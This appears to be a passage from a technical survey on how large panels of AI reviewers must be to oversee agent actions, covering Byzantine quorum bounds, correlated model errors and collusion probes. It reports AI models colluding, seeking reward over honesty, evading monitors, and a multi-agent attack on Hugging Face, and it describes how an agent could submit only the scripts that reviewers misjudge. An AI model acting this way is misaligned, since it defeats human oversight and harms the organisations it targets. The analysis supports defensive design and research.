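The network's layout affected even GPT-5.6 Sol's results. In a network of nine tightly connected groups of four, it failed in all 30 games without messages and succeeded in 18 of 30 when neighbours could exchange messages. Agents that follow the majority of their neighbours can get stuck when each small group has settled on its own colour. An oversight quorum is usually smaller and can let all its members communicate directly, which should make agreement easier. But Jones and colleagues included no liars in their games, and members that readily follow the majority could be misled if several others lied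 together.

*Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks* (Gao, 2026) separated agreement among the models from the result a program computes from their answers. Groups of GPT-5.6 or Claude 5.5 agents had to estimate how many workers a company needed in each of three roles. Each agent knew one relevant fact. After ten rounds of messages, a program took the median estimate for each role.

In the harder of two tasks, six agents had to notice that two facts described the same contract and that another contract had been cancelled. When agents could explain their estimates, the median was within one worker of the correct answer for every role in 164 of 240 runs, but the individual estimates were within one worker of each other in only 100. In 72 runs, the median was accurate even though the agents disagreed.

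Gao told the agents that a median would decide the result and never asked them to agree, so their disagreement in those 72 runs does not show that they were unable to agree. The runs do show that a panel can produce a good decision without consensus among its models. The disagreement would matter only if each agent acted on its own estimate.

### Leaving the protocol to a program

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes a system in which one group of models answers a question and a second group scores each answer on five criteria. Ordinary code then delivers every evaluator's scores to all the other evaluators, computes the geometric median of each answer's scores and selects the answer with the highest result. A liar can submit false scores, but it cannot stall the group by arguing or persuade another evaluator to change its scores.

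The design assumes signatures, a known limit on message delays and an honest majority. Under these conditions, 2f+1 members are enough. Jo and Park tested its resistance to liars on one example question. They started with eight honest evaluators, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3, and added liars that gave a bad answer 100 points and every other answer zero. The system chose a correct answer with up to six liars and the bad answer with seven.

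With seven liars, the eight honest evaluators were still a majority. They agreed that the bad answer was poor, giving it between 0 and 39 points, but their scores for good answers varied widely, and the liars exploited that spread. Jo and Park attribute the failure to the limit of the geometric median, which they put at six liars in a group of fifteen. The ordinary median of the total scores would still have worked with seven liars in this example, giving 66 points to each of two correct answers and 39 to the bad one.

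Code can also apply a badly chosen rule perfectly. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement* describes such a flaw in its own protocol, in which a program certifies a panel's verdict once 2f+1 members support it. Suppose a panel of ten, including two liars, must decide whether the evidence supports a claim. The eight honest members split five to three in favour of "insufficient". Both liars vote "support", which ties the vote at five each. The published tie-breaking rule favours "support", and five votes are enough for a certificate when f is two. The liars have turned the honest minority's view into a certified verdict, and every honest member agrees on the result.

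As a fix, *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* requires a lead of at least one vote. In its tests, this lowered the share of cases with a certified verdict by at most two percentage points. But if the honest members split four to four, the two liars can still give either side a six-to-four lead.

The stricter overlap rule for quorums, 2q−n > f, requires seven votes instead of five when two of the ten members are liars. At least five of any seven supporters must then be honest, so most of the eight honest members always back a certified verdict. In the original example, neither side would have reached seven votes, so the panel would have returned no verdict.

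## What if honest replicas make mistakes?

Classical replication uses deterministic programs, whose outputs depend only on the requests they process. Schneider counts a component as faulty once its behaviour departs from its specification. Two non-faulty replicas that process the same requests in the same order therefore give the same correct output. Any replica that makes a mistake counts as faulty under this definition, so a limit on the number of faulty replicas also limits how many can make mistakes.

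An AI reviewer can receive the same script and evidence as the other reviewers, follow the protocol exactly and still cast a wrong vote. Whether this makes it faulty depends on what its specification covers. If the specification requires a correct verdict, every mistaken reviewer is faulty and counts toward f. If the specification covers only how reviewers exchange and count votes, the mistaken reviewer is honest, and the 3f+1 bound does not protect against its mistake. In *The Honest Quorum Problem*, He and Yu use the narrower specification and count mistakes separately from lies.

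### Agreement and truth

Honest mistakes would do less harm if replicas that were wrong usually disagreed with one another. Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agreement Is Not Validity* with GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5, which come from three different companies. Each model read 100 excerpts from maths tutoring sessions and chose one of six labels for why the student had gone wrong, including one for excerpts that didn't contain enough information. Two researchers labelled the same excerpts and settled their disagreements without seeing the models' answers.

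Cohn and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The models scored between 0.755 and 0.781 with one another, but only between 0.524 and 0.597 with the researchers' final labels. The models all tended to blame a misunderstood concept when the researchers saw a different cause. Someone who saw only the models' agreement with one another would have overestimated how often they matched the researchers. The researchers' labels may also be wrong, since the two researchers initially disagreed on 29 of the 100 excerpts.

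Discussion does not reliably correct shared errors. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) reports that when groups of small open models discussed factual claims, some groups confidently agreed on false ones. It recommends first testing pairs of agents on claims known to be false, to see which way their beliefs drift.

### Why counting votes is not enough

He and Yu prove that no rule based only on the votes and who cast them can guarantee a true verdict. Suppose an agent asks to delete a backup folder. The evidence gives the folder's name, size and date, but doesn't show whether the company has any other restore points. Compare two situations:

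1. Other restore points exist, so the deletion is safe. All the reviewers vote "safe".
2. The folder holds the only restore points. The reviewers are honest, but they all wrongly assume that there are others, and they vote "safe".

The deployment server receives the same votes, signatures and fingerprints in both situations, so a rule that depends only on these can't approve the harmless deletion without also approving the disastrous one. Requiring a unanimous vote or adding reviewers doesn't help, because every reviewer could make the same mistake. The only such rule that avoids this problem is one that never approves anything.

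The proof places no restriction on honest mistakes and even allows every reviewer to be wrong with certainty. Real reviewers are usually better than that, so their votes still carry information. But a guarantee needs something more than the votes. He and Yu list four possible additions, of which a designer needs at least one:

- a program that always computes correctly whether an action is acceptable;
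- a trusted verifier that checks the action;
- evidence that establishes the answer independently of the votes;
- a limit on how many honest replicas wrongly endorse a bad action.

For the backup folder, the server could look for other restore points in the backup catalogue, or require a record of a successful test restore from another copy. If such a check settles the question, the panel's opinion is hardly needed. A limit on mistaken endorsements is useful for questions that still require judgement, and He and Yu base their theory on such a limit.

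### Separate limits for lies and mistakes

The theory adds two numbers to f:

- *e* is the largest number of honest replicas that wrongly endorse the same bad action.
- *u* is the largest number of honest replicas whose support for a good action is unusable, because they reject it, abstain, answer too late or give an answer that the counter cannot match with the others.

Neither number includes replicas that lie. Each comes with a stated confidence, so "e is 2 at 95% confidence" means the chance of more than two honest replicas endorsing a bad action is at most 5%. Mistakes about different actions are counted separately. If honest replica A approves one bad script and honest replica B approves another, e is still 1, because neither script received more than one mistaken vote.

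As before, q is the number of "safe" votes that a change needs. It has to meet three conditions:

- **q > f+e.** A bad change can collect votes from f liars and e mistaken honest replicas, and these must not be enough.
- **2q−n > f.** This is the overlap rule derived earlier for signed votes without a deadline. It prevents two conflicting verdicts from both reaching a quorum.
- **q ≤ n−f−u.** A good change can count on the honest replicas except for the u whose support is unusable, and these must be enough.

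The overlap rule does not include e because an honest replica signs only one verdict per case, even when that verdict is wrong.

A suitable q exists only if the panel is large enough. Since q must be greater than f+e but no greater than n−f−u, f+e must be less than n−f−u, which gives **n > 2f+e+u**. The overlap rule can also be written as q > (n+f)/2, so (n+f)/2 must also be less than n−f−u, which gives **n > 3f+2u**. The panel must satisfy both inequalities. If honest replicas never make mistakes, e and u are zero and the two inequalities reduce to the familiar n > 3f.

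In n > 3f+2u, u is multiplied by 2 because each unusable vote lowers the largest possible quorum by one, which reduces the guaranteed overlap between any two quorums by two.

### Six reviewers or ten

Take a panel with at most one liar, at most two honest reviewers who wrongly endorse the same bad change, and at most one whose support for a good change is unusable. In symbols, f=1, e=2 and u=1. Both inequalities then require n to be greater than 5, so six reviewers are enough:

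| n | Smallest q that stops bad changes | Smallest q that prevents conflicting verdicts | Largest q that good changes can reach | Suitable q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | None |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 or 6 |

The six reviewers are A to F, and D is lying. If A and B misread a bad script as safe, their votes and D's make three, one short of the quorum of four. If the script is good but D withholds its vote and A wrongly objects, the other four can still approve it. Any two groups of four share at least two reviewers, at least one of them honest, so conflicting verdicts cannot both reach four votes.

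A designer could instead treat every mistaken reviewer as a liar. The panel would then have to tolerate f+e=3 liars, so the 3f+1 formula would require 3×3+1=10 reviewers. He and Yu call this method deliberately pessimistic, because it assumes that mistaken reviewers might also send different verdicts to different members.

The panel can have four fewer reviewers only if honest members never give different members different verdicts. A language model that discusses the script with B and C in separate conversations could easily contradict itself by mistake, so even a panel without liars needs a program that sends every member an identical copy of each verdict.

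With a trusted counter, the overlap rule is unnecessary and only n > 2f+e+u remains. In this example that still means six reviewers, since q must be at least 4 and no more than n−2. A trusted counter reduces the size of the panel only when f+u is greater than e:

| f | e | u | Smallest panel without a trusted counter | Smallest panel with a trusted counter | 3(f+e)+1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
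| 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 7 |

The last row shows that treating mistaken reviewers as liars can make the panel too small, because the formula 3(f+e)+1 leaves out u. The formula gives seven reviewers with a quorum of five, but a good change gets only four votes if the liar withholds its vote and two honest reviewers fail to support it.

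If a panel has a trusted counter and its designer cares only about stopping bad changes, f+e+1 reviewers with vetoes are enough. That means four reviewers when f is 1 and e is 2, rather than the earlier figure of two, which assumed that honest reviewers never err. With four, any single mistaken objection blocks a good change.

Honest mistakes can also use up the margin that a designer intended for liars. Jo and Park saw this when they added lying evaluators to their system. With three to six liars, the system still chose a correct answer, but some honest agents' answers scored lower than the liar's. They concluded that a group can tolerate the full theoretical number of liars only if the honest members' answers are good enough.

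### Measuring e and u

He and Yu propose estimating e and u from cases with known answers. For each bad case, the designer counts how many honest replicas approve it, then sets e high enough that few cases exceed it, with an allowance for the limited sample size. The designer estimates u from the good cases in the same way.

They illustrate this with 1,000 hypothetical changes to cloud permissions, half of them bad. Seven replicas judge the changes, and at most one is lying. For seven copies of one model, He and Yu assume that e is 5 and u is 2. The threshold for approval would then have to be seven votes to stop bad changes, but a good change could count on only four, so no threshold works. For a panel drawn from three model families, they assume that e is 2 and u is 1, and a threshold of five works.

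e and u describe a particular panel, and both can grow when its membership changes, so ten copies of the single model may not be enough even though the inequalities might suggest they are. If the three extra copies made the same mistakes as the others, e would rise from 5 to 8 and the panel would again be too small. He and Yu prove that adding copies cannot reduce the risk below the probability of a common cause that already misleads enough of them to reach the threshold.

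All the figures in this illustration are invented. *The Honest Quorum Problem* describes tests that could count against the theory, such as checking whether panels of different models have a lower e, but it reports no experiments.

He and Yu are also developing a related system, the prototype in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, as part of their OpenKedge project. They present it as a possible application of the newer theory. Their tests measured how often the panel approved unsafe changes, but did not estimate e or u. The tests also did not check the simple threshold q, because the prototype weighted each vote by the validator's authority and estimated reliability. The unsafe approval rate of 0.3% amounts to about two approvals in 600 trials, from 120 unsafe scenarios run five times each. He and Yu generated the scenarios from templates and warn that these may underrepresent rare interactions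 between cloud services.

Estimating rare failures takes many cases. Suppose that none of 500 randomly chosen bad cases misleads more than e honest replicas. At 95% confidence, the true share of bad cases that mislead more than e could still be as high as 0.6%. Showing that this share is below one in a million would take about three million cases without an exception.

The hypothetical example's 5% target would allow one bad change in twenty to mislead more honest reviewers than the panel was designed to tolerate. On the panel of six, three mistaken reviewers and one liar would be enough to approve such a change.

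The test cases also need correct labels. A program can often check whether a permission is too broad, but other cases depend on expert judgement, and experts may disagree, as the researchers did over the tutoring excerpts. He and Yu therefore recommend recording uncertainty about the labels separately from the replicas' errors.

### When the measurements stop applying

Error rates on ordinary cases are a poor guide when an adversary chooses the cases. In the running example, the coding agent writes the scripts that the reviewers judge. Suppose four of the five honest reviewers on the panel of six misread the same 1% of bad scripts. A calibration that tolerates exceptions in 5% of cases could still set e at 2. An agent that learned to recognize those scripts could submit only those, and each would get the four votes it needs without a liar's vote.

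He and Yu acknowledge this weakness. They say that if an adversary can choose the cases, e must hold for every case it could submit, or f must include the replicas it can influence. Some attacks leave no workable threshold under either approach. For example, if an instruction hidden in the script sways every honest reviewer, e equals n−f, so the condition q > f+e requires more votes than the panel has members.

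A change to one of the models also invalidates the measurements. He and Yu suggest that a calibration typically expire after 30 days, and immediately if a model's weights, its tools or the documents it consults change. They also recommend running a fixed set of test cases continuously, because a company that uses models through an online service may not learn of every update.

During a new calibration, they would refer decisions to people or use a stricter threshold, such as n−f votes, which is five on the panel of six. But that threshold stops a bad change only if no more than three honest reviewers endorse it, and nobody has measured whether that is still true after an update.

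Calibration cannot detect a replica that votes as a good reviewer would until a case matters to it. If it then votes "safe" on a script it knows to be dangerous, it is lying rather than mistaken, so it counts towards f. Such a replica might even be more likely to be chosen, because He and Yu's method favours panels that make few errors in testing.

If two of the six reviewers behave this way, f is 2 instead of 1. The two liars and two mistaken reviewers can then cast the four votes needed to approve a bad change. Measuring e and u more carefully would not prevent this, so the designer still needs a separate justification for the limit on liars.

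### Verdicts in free text

The thresholds also assume that whoever counts the verdicts can tell which ones match. In He and Yu's model, each replica must endorse, reject or abstain. Anyone counting free-text verdicts must first sort them into classes like these, and may group verdicts that differ or separate verdicts that match.

In an example from He and Yu, two models write the same cloud storage permission but list its parts in a different order. A counter that compares fingerprints of the raw text would treat these as different answers, and a good change could fail for lack of matching votes. Rewriting both in a standard form solves this. The counter makes the opposite error if it groups together votes for different things. For example, two reviewers may approve the same permission, but one thinks it covers only a folder and the other thinks it includes all the subfolders.

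A designer might count only verdicts that rest on similar reasons. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* tested this by converting each agent's explanation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measuring the angle between explanations. The test accepted explanations within 37 degrees of a central one. A tenth of the honest explanations lay more than 57 degrees from their centre. The most evasive attacks kept the majority's verdict but corrupted the reasoning, and 90% of them fell within the 37-degree limit.

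A stricter output format reduced the spread of honest answers about twentyfold, which made corrupted reasoning easier to distinguish. But requiring similar reasons did not make the verdicts safer. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement* proves that whenever a verdict has enough similar explanations behind it to guarantee that it reflects the honest members' views, the vote margin alone already guarantees this. In its tests, the rule that compared reasons certified the same tasks as the rule that only counted verdicts.

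## Does the bound assume that liars act independently?

The 3f+1 bound does not assume that liars act independently, although a common objection to using it for AI panels is that replicas might collude. Lamport and colleagues require the loyal generals to agree even though the traitors "may do anything they wish", which includes planning their lies together. Their rules for signed messages even let one traitor forge another's signature, to allow for collusion.

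The proof that 3f members are too few uses this freedom. In it, one member runs the programs of up to f others, so when that member lies, all f liars follow a single plan. The guarantee for 3f+1 members also covers this case, so a panel of seven running OM(2) withstands two liars whether they share a plan or have never exchanged a message. The condition q > f for a trusted counter also allows for a shared plan, because it is based on the assumption that all f liars vote "safe" on the same bad change.

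Independence matters at an earlier step, when a designer argues that no more than f members will be faulty. In *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, Castro and Liskov write, "We assume independent node failures." In the same section, they allow for an adversary that "can coordinate faulty nodes". These statements are compatible because machines can become faulty independently and then coordinate. If four machines had the same root password, one theft could make all four faulty, so Castro and Liskov recommend a different password and a different administrator for each machine. Four copies of one AI model can have separate passwords and administrators, but they have the same weights.

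### How a common cause changes the risk

Suppose, for illustration, that each replica has a 5% chance of being deceptive, independently of the others. A panel of four then has no liars with probability 0.95⁴, or 81.5%, and exactly one with probability 4×0.05×0.95³, or 17.1%. That leaves a 1.4% chance of two or more, which is too many for a panel designed to tolerate one.

Suppose instead that deception has one common cause, so that either all the replicas are deceptive, again with a 5% chance, or none are. The risk that more than f replicas are deceptive is then 5% for a panel of any size.

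A mixed case is more realistic. With probability 1%, a common cause makes every replica deceptive. Otherwise each replica is deceptive independently with a probability of about 4%, which keeps its overall chance at 5%. The table gives the probability that more than f replicas are deceptive:

| n | f | All independent | 1% common cause, the rest independent | 5% common cause only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
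| 1 | 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 1 | 1.40% | 1.92% | 5% |
| 7 | 2 | 0.38% | 1.20% | 5% |
| 10 | 3 | 0.10% | 1.05% | 5% |
| 13 | 4 | 0.03% | 1.01% | 5% |

Going from four replicas to ten cuts the risk to about a fourteenth of its original level if the replicas are independent, but only to a little over half in the mixed case. With ten replicas, the common cause accounts for more than 95% of the remaining risk, so adding more would barely reduce it. A designer who tested one replica at a time could not tell which column applied, because each replica is deceptive 5% of the time in all three.

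### Why more copies cannot remove the risk

The middle column never falls below 1%, which illustrates the limit that He and Yu proved for added copies. Their proof is short. Let C be the event that a common cause leads enough replicas to approve the same bad change to reach the threshold. Let A be the event that a bad change is approved for any reason. Whenever C happens, A happens too, so A is at least as probable as C:

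P(A) ≥ P(C)

The chance that more than f replicas are deceptive is at least the chance that a common cause makes more than f of them deceptive. Adding copies that the same cause affects does not lower that second chance. He and Yu state this result for honest replicas that make mistakes, but the same reasoning works for liars.

The floor exists only if the affected replicas can do the damage by themselves. If a common cause affects four of ten replicas and a change needs seven votes, the other six can still block the change. The number of groups that fail separately can therefore matter more than the number of replicas.

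He and Yu also warn that measuring how often pairs of replicas fail together does not reveal how often many of them do. Suppose three reviewers judge 1,000 bad scripts, and a script runs only if all three approve it. Each reviewer approves 100 scripts, and each pair has 10 approvals in common. With these same error rates and overlaps, 10 bad scripts run if every pair has the same 10 in common, and none run if each pair has a different 10 in common.

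### Copies of one model

With copies of one model, the common cause can be their training. Suppose training has left a model with a lasting tendency to approve changes that weaken the monitoring of AI systems. If A, B, C and D are copies of that model, they all share the tendency. The number of liars on the panel is then likely to be close to zero in most cases and close to n in the cases that trigger the tendency.

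The copies do not have to exchange messages to act together. Each reads the same script with the same weights and casts the same vote. Isolating the reviewers, as He and Yu's prototype does, stops them from planning together but not from acting alike. An agreement protocol doesn't help either, because none of the copies equivocates. They all report "safe" to everyone, and the protocol delivers a unanimous verdict. If the coding agent that wrote the script is another copy, it has the same disposition as its reviewers.

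In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model does what its developers intend or what it believes is rewarded by its *grader*, the automated process that scores its output. The second disposition, reward-seeking, can grow during training. Ordinary tests cannot distinguish the two when the grader rewards what the developers want.

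They therefore took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to either keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to finish the work.

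The early version broke its promise in 40% of runs when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing and in 24% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The late version did so in 87% and 9% of runs, respectively, so its honesty depended much more on what it had learned about the grader.

We can use these rates to see what would happen on a panel of copies, if breaking the promise counted as a fault and each copy's choice were a separate draw:

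| Version | What it believes the grader rewards | Chance that one copy breaks its promise | Chance that more than 1 of 4 do | Chance that more than 3 of 10 do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Finishing the task | 40% | 52% | 62% |
| Early | Honesty | 24% | 24% | 20% |
| Late | Finishing the task | 87% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| Late | Honesty | 9% | 4% | 0.9% |

Adding copies makes the panel safer if the model believes that honesty is to its advantage, and less safe if it believes the opposite. The designer's main uncertainty is which belief the model holds, and adding copies does not reduce it.

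Breaking a promise in a coding test differs from casting a false vote, and models normally receive safety training before release. But the pattern appeared across 14 coding evaluations. As training went on, the o3 versions increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users or developers, while how often they sided with users over developers changed comparatively little.

### When many copies acted together

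In July 2026, many of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research and reported the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a shared message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved were instances of one internal research model, and the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol.

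Of 533 agents that were already active on the board before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. Under the 3f+1 bound, a panel of 533 could tolerate 177 faulty members, but about 480 or more of these agents took part. Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their assigned task, and at least one refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. A search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting humans to unwanted activity. None did, so a safeguard that needed only one agent to raise the alarm would also have failed.

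The incident is at most indirect evidence about how a panel of reviewers would behave. Nobody asked these agents for a verdict, and an agent that never volunteers a report might still answer truthfully when asked. The agents also communicated extensively, so their behaviour doesn't show that copies act alike when isolated. They had similar tasks, many of them impossible, and the 533 had already chosen to use the board. One OpenAI researcher suggested that training to collaborate with other agents might have contributed, which would be a common cause of the kind described above. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and warned that this model had taken part in the attack and might have made errors or misled the investigators.

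Instances of GPT-5.6 Sol joined the attack alongside the internal model, so two models from one company don't necessarily form two separate failure groups. How often models from different companies fail together has to be measured.

### Why copies might diverge

Model instances with identical weights can make different choices. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, set up simulated committees whose members were all instances of the small open model Qwen3-14B. Each committee chose between a fair option and a worse one. In one set of 900 discussions, some members received a private invitation to secretly steer the others towards the worse option, which said they could choose whether to join. Of the invited members, 1,802 joined and 560 refused. They shared the same model and the same kind of prompt, but their names and places in the speaking order differed, and the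 cases varied between committees.

This amount of divergence could make a veto useful. If each copy independently had a 76% chance of joining, as in this experiment, all the copies would join 34% of the time in a group of four and 7% of the time in a group of ten. Otherwise, at least one copy would refuse and could block the bad change. But at the same rate, a panel of four that tolerates only one liar would have more than one 96% of the time.

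Both calculations assume that copies on the same committee choose independently. The totals could also arise if every member of a committee joined in about three quarters of the cases and every member refused in the rest. All four copies would then join 76% of the time, and a veto would help much less. Members who discuss the invitation privately, as they did in this experiment, are likely to influence one another. The totals also depend on how Mohsin and Rahman counted joiners. They counted a member as joining if it either agreed in private or voted for the worse option. Under a stricter rule that required both, only 674 members joined.

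A designer can try to make copies diverge by giving them different prompts, evidence, roles or incentives. One copy might look only for security flaws, while another checks backups and a third looks for reasons to block the change. Højmark and colleagues support the idea that context affects a model's behavior, since they treat reward-seeking as something a model does in particular kinds of situation rather than as a fixed trait. A model might reason about graders during a coding task but not in ordinary conversation.

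However, the shift from 87% to 9% came from further training, and a new prompt may have less effect. Højmark and colleagues chose training partly because a model might not believe an implausible claim in its prompt. Disagreement on ordinary cases is also weak evidence of disagreement on the cases that matter. The security reviewer and the backup reviewer may often disagree about clean-up scripts and still both approve a change that their shared disposition favours. A designer would have to test them on changes of that kind, but may not know what the disposition is.

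### Detecting a coalition

If a designer could detect collusion reliably, the panel could stop before a deceptive majority did harm. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) tried to detect collusion by probing the models' internal activations. They trained the probes on committee discussions in which some members had instructions to collude, then combined the probes' scores for all members of a group.

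The researchers tested the method on a card game in which two players passed hidden signals through ordinary table talk. They measured success as the probability that a colluding group receives a higher score than an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The best method for each of four models achieved between 0.99 and 1.00. Reading the conversation worked much less well. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 to look for suspicious behaviour, it marked every game as collusive, including the honest ones, according to Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?*

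The probes transferred only partly to collusion that nobody had instructed. This seriously limits their use on an oversight panel, since its designer will not have told the reviewers to collude. A likely reason, which Mohsin and Rahman found, is that in earlier tests every colluder was told to collude and no honest agent was, so a probe could succeed just by detecting the instruction.

Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the instruction to collude and refused it. A probe trained by the method of Rose and colleagues scored 0.46 at separating colluders from refusers, about the same as guessing. A probe trained with refusers among its examples scored 1.00. Its score fell to 0.61 when Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction and the private messages from the model's input, which shows that it had relied mostly on the prompt.

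Some information about the decision itself remained. A probe trained on agents that had chosen freely whether to join scored 0.73 under the same conditions. Used as a monitor, with the prompts left in place, it caught 45% of attempts to collude, with false alarms in 1% of other discussions.

Another of their tests is closer to the problem of a disposition acquired in training. Mohsin and Rahman trained the goal of colluding into the weights of some agents, so no prompt mentioned it, and the probes separated these agents from honest ones with a score of 0.995. This is encouraging, although they note that the probes may have detected some other trace of the extra training.

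Their committees always included at least one honest member, and some detection methods depend on this. One method looks for the subgroup whose scores are furthest above everyone else's. If all the copies on a panel have the same disposition, any subgroup may not stand out. A probe could instead compare each member with a fixed standard, but the designer would need examples of honest behaviour to set it. If the disposition arose in ordinary training, there may be no version of the model known to be honest. Models can also sometimes evade monitoring, so a panel that raises no alarm may still be dishonest.

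### Can rewards keep replicas honest?

The Byzantine model makes no assumption about what faulty members want. Game theory allows further conclusions about members that lie only when it benefits them. In *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (2006), Ittai Abraham, Danny Dolev, Rica Gonen and Joseph Halpern considered groups in which up to k members may form a coalition to pursue their own interests and up to t others may behave arbitrarily.

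They call a set of strategies *k-resilient* if no coalition of up to k members can make any of its own members better off by deviating together. The set is *t-immune* if up to t members can behave arbitrarily without leaving the others worse off. A *(k,t)-robust* set withstands a coalition of up to k members and arbitrary behaviour by up to t others at the same time.

Abraham and colleagues considered a group with a trusted mediator, which receives everyone's information privately and advises each member what to do. They proved that the members can replace the mediator by talking among themselves, and keep the same robust outcome, whenever n > 3k+3t, even if nobody knows how much the members value each result.

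For a coalition of two and one arbitrary member, the condition requires ten members, the same number that the 3f+1 formula gives if all three count as Byzantine. Knowing that some liars are self-interested therefore doesn't by itself reduce the number of members required. The requirement falls to n > 2k+3t, or eight members in this example, if the members' preferences are known and the others have a *punishment strategy*, a joint response that would leave everyone worse off than if they had all cooperated.

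On the code-review panel, a punishment might be to block every change for a day. That would deter a replica whose goal is to get changes run, but it would help one whose goal is to stop all work. The designer therefore needs to know the replicas' goals, which are uncertain if the model is deceptive.

The result also assumes that a robust outcome already exists when a mediator is present. It does not give members a reason to be honest if they would gain by lying to the mediator. A panel with a trusted counter already has a party that could act as mediator, so its designer doesn't need the larger number and can concentrate on what to reward.

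Rewarding each reviewer that votes with the majority would not work. If four copies all vote "safe" on a dangerous script, they all receive the reward, and none would gain by switching to "unsafe". The deployment server has to reward correct verdicts instead, so someone must check at least some verdicts independently.

Suppose auditors check a tenth of approved scripts and always recognize a bad one. If getting a bad script through is worth G to a replica, the penalty for being caught must exceed 10G to deter it. No penalty would deter a replica that would accept any loss to get one particular script approved. In Abraham and colleagues' terms, the designer would have to count that replica among the t arbitrary members.

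Penalties on individual replicas may also fail if the replicas try to help one another succeed. In the incident that METR investigated, some agents risked failing their own tasks to get results that would help the others. An agent that takes such a risk for the group might accept a penalty for the same reason.

The late version of o3 kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so rewards can strongly influence behaviour. But Højmark and colleagues argue that an approval-seeking model will choose what looks correct to a flawed grader over what is correct. If auditors regularly missed one kind of dangerous script, training on their judgements could teach the model that it can approve such scripts without being penalised. Every copy of the model would then have the same incentive to vote "safe" on them.

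## How often do AI models make the same mistakes?

A designer who worries that copies of one model will fail together can use different models instead, as deVadoss and Artzt recommend. This helps only to the extent that the models fail on different cases. Engineers once hoped that different versions of ordinary software would do so, and an experiment in the 1980s tested this.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

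In *N-version programming*, several people each write a program for the same task without consulting one another, and a system runs all the versions and takes the majority result. The method's promised reliability depends on the programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, using 27 programs by students at two American universities. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already gone through several million tests.

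Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs. If they had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. Some parts of the task were easy to get wrong. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. Contact between classmates doesn't explain the shared failures, since the common faults in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities.

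Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students objected that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. They cited their own experiment with six programs, in which identical faults were rare. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that different faults can also make programs fail on the same input, so counting identical faults does not test independence. They added that a NASA-led study of 20 programs had confirmed their result. In 2005, Cai, Lyu and Vouk still called the matter debatable in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*. Butler and Finelli raised a further problem in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, which is that experiments cannot establish that a system's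 versions fail independently if the system must almost never fail.

Voting still helped in Knight and Leveson's experiment, where a single program failed on 0.07% of inputs on average and a majority vote of three failed on 0.004%, about 18 times less often. We calculate from the individual failure rates that if the programs had failed independently, a vote of three would have failed about 600 times less often than a single program.

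### The same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the average across pairs of models was 60%. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

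After adjusting for accuracy, Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different companies, by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face questions and 2 on HELM. Accuracy had a larger effect on HELM, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 14 points more often than two average models.

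A panel that votes "safe" or "unsafe" has only one wrong answer per case, so two mistaken reviewers always agree. What matters for such a panel is how often its members are wrong about the same case. Raw agreement is a poor guide to this, because two accurate models agree often just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for accuracy with a measure called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement):

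CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models give the same answer, calculated from the probability that each assigns to every option. Expected agreement is the chance that two independent models would give the same answer if they had the same accuracies as these two and their mistakes were spread evenly over the wrong options. CAPA is 0 if the models agree only as much as expected, and 1 if they always agree.

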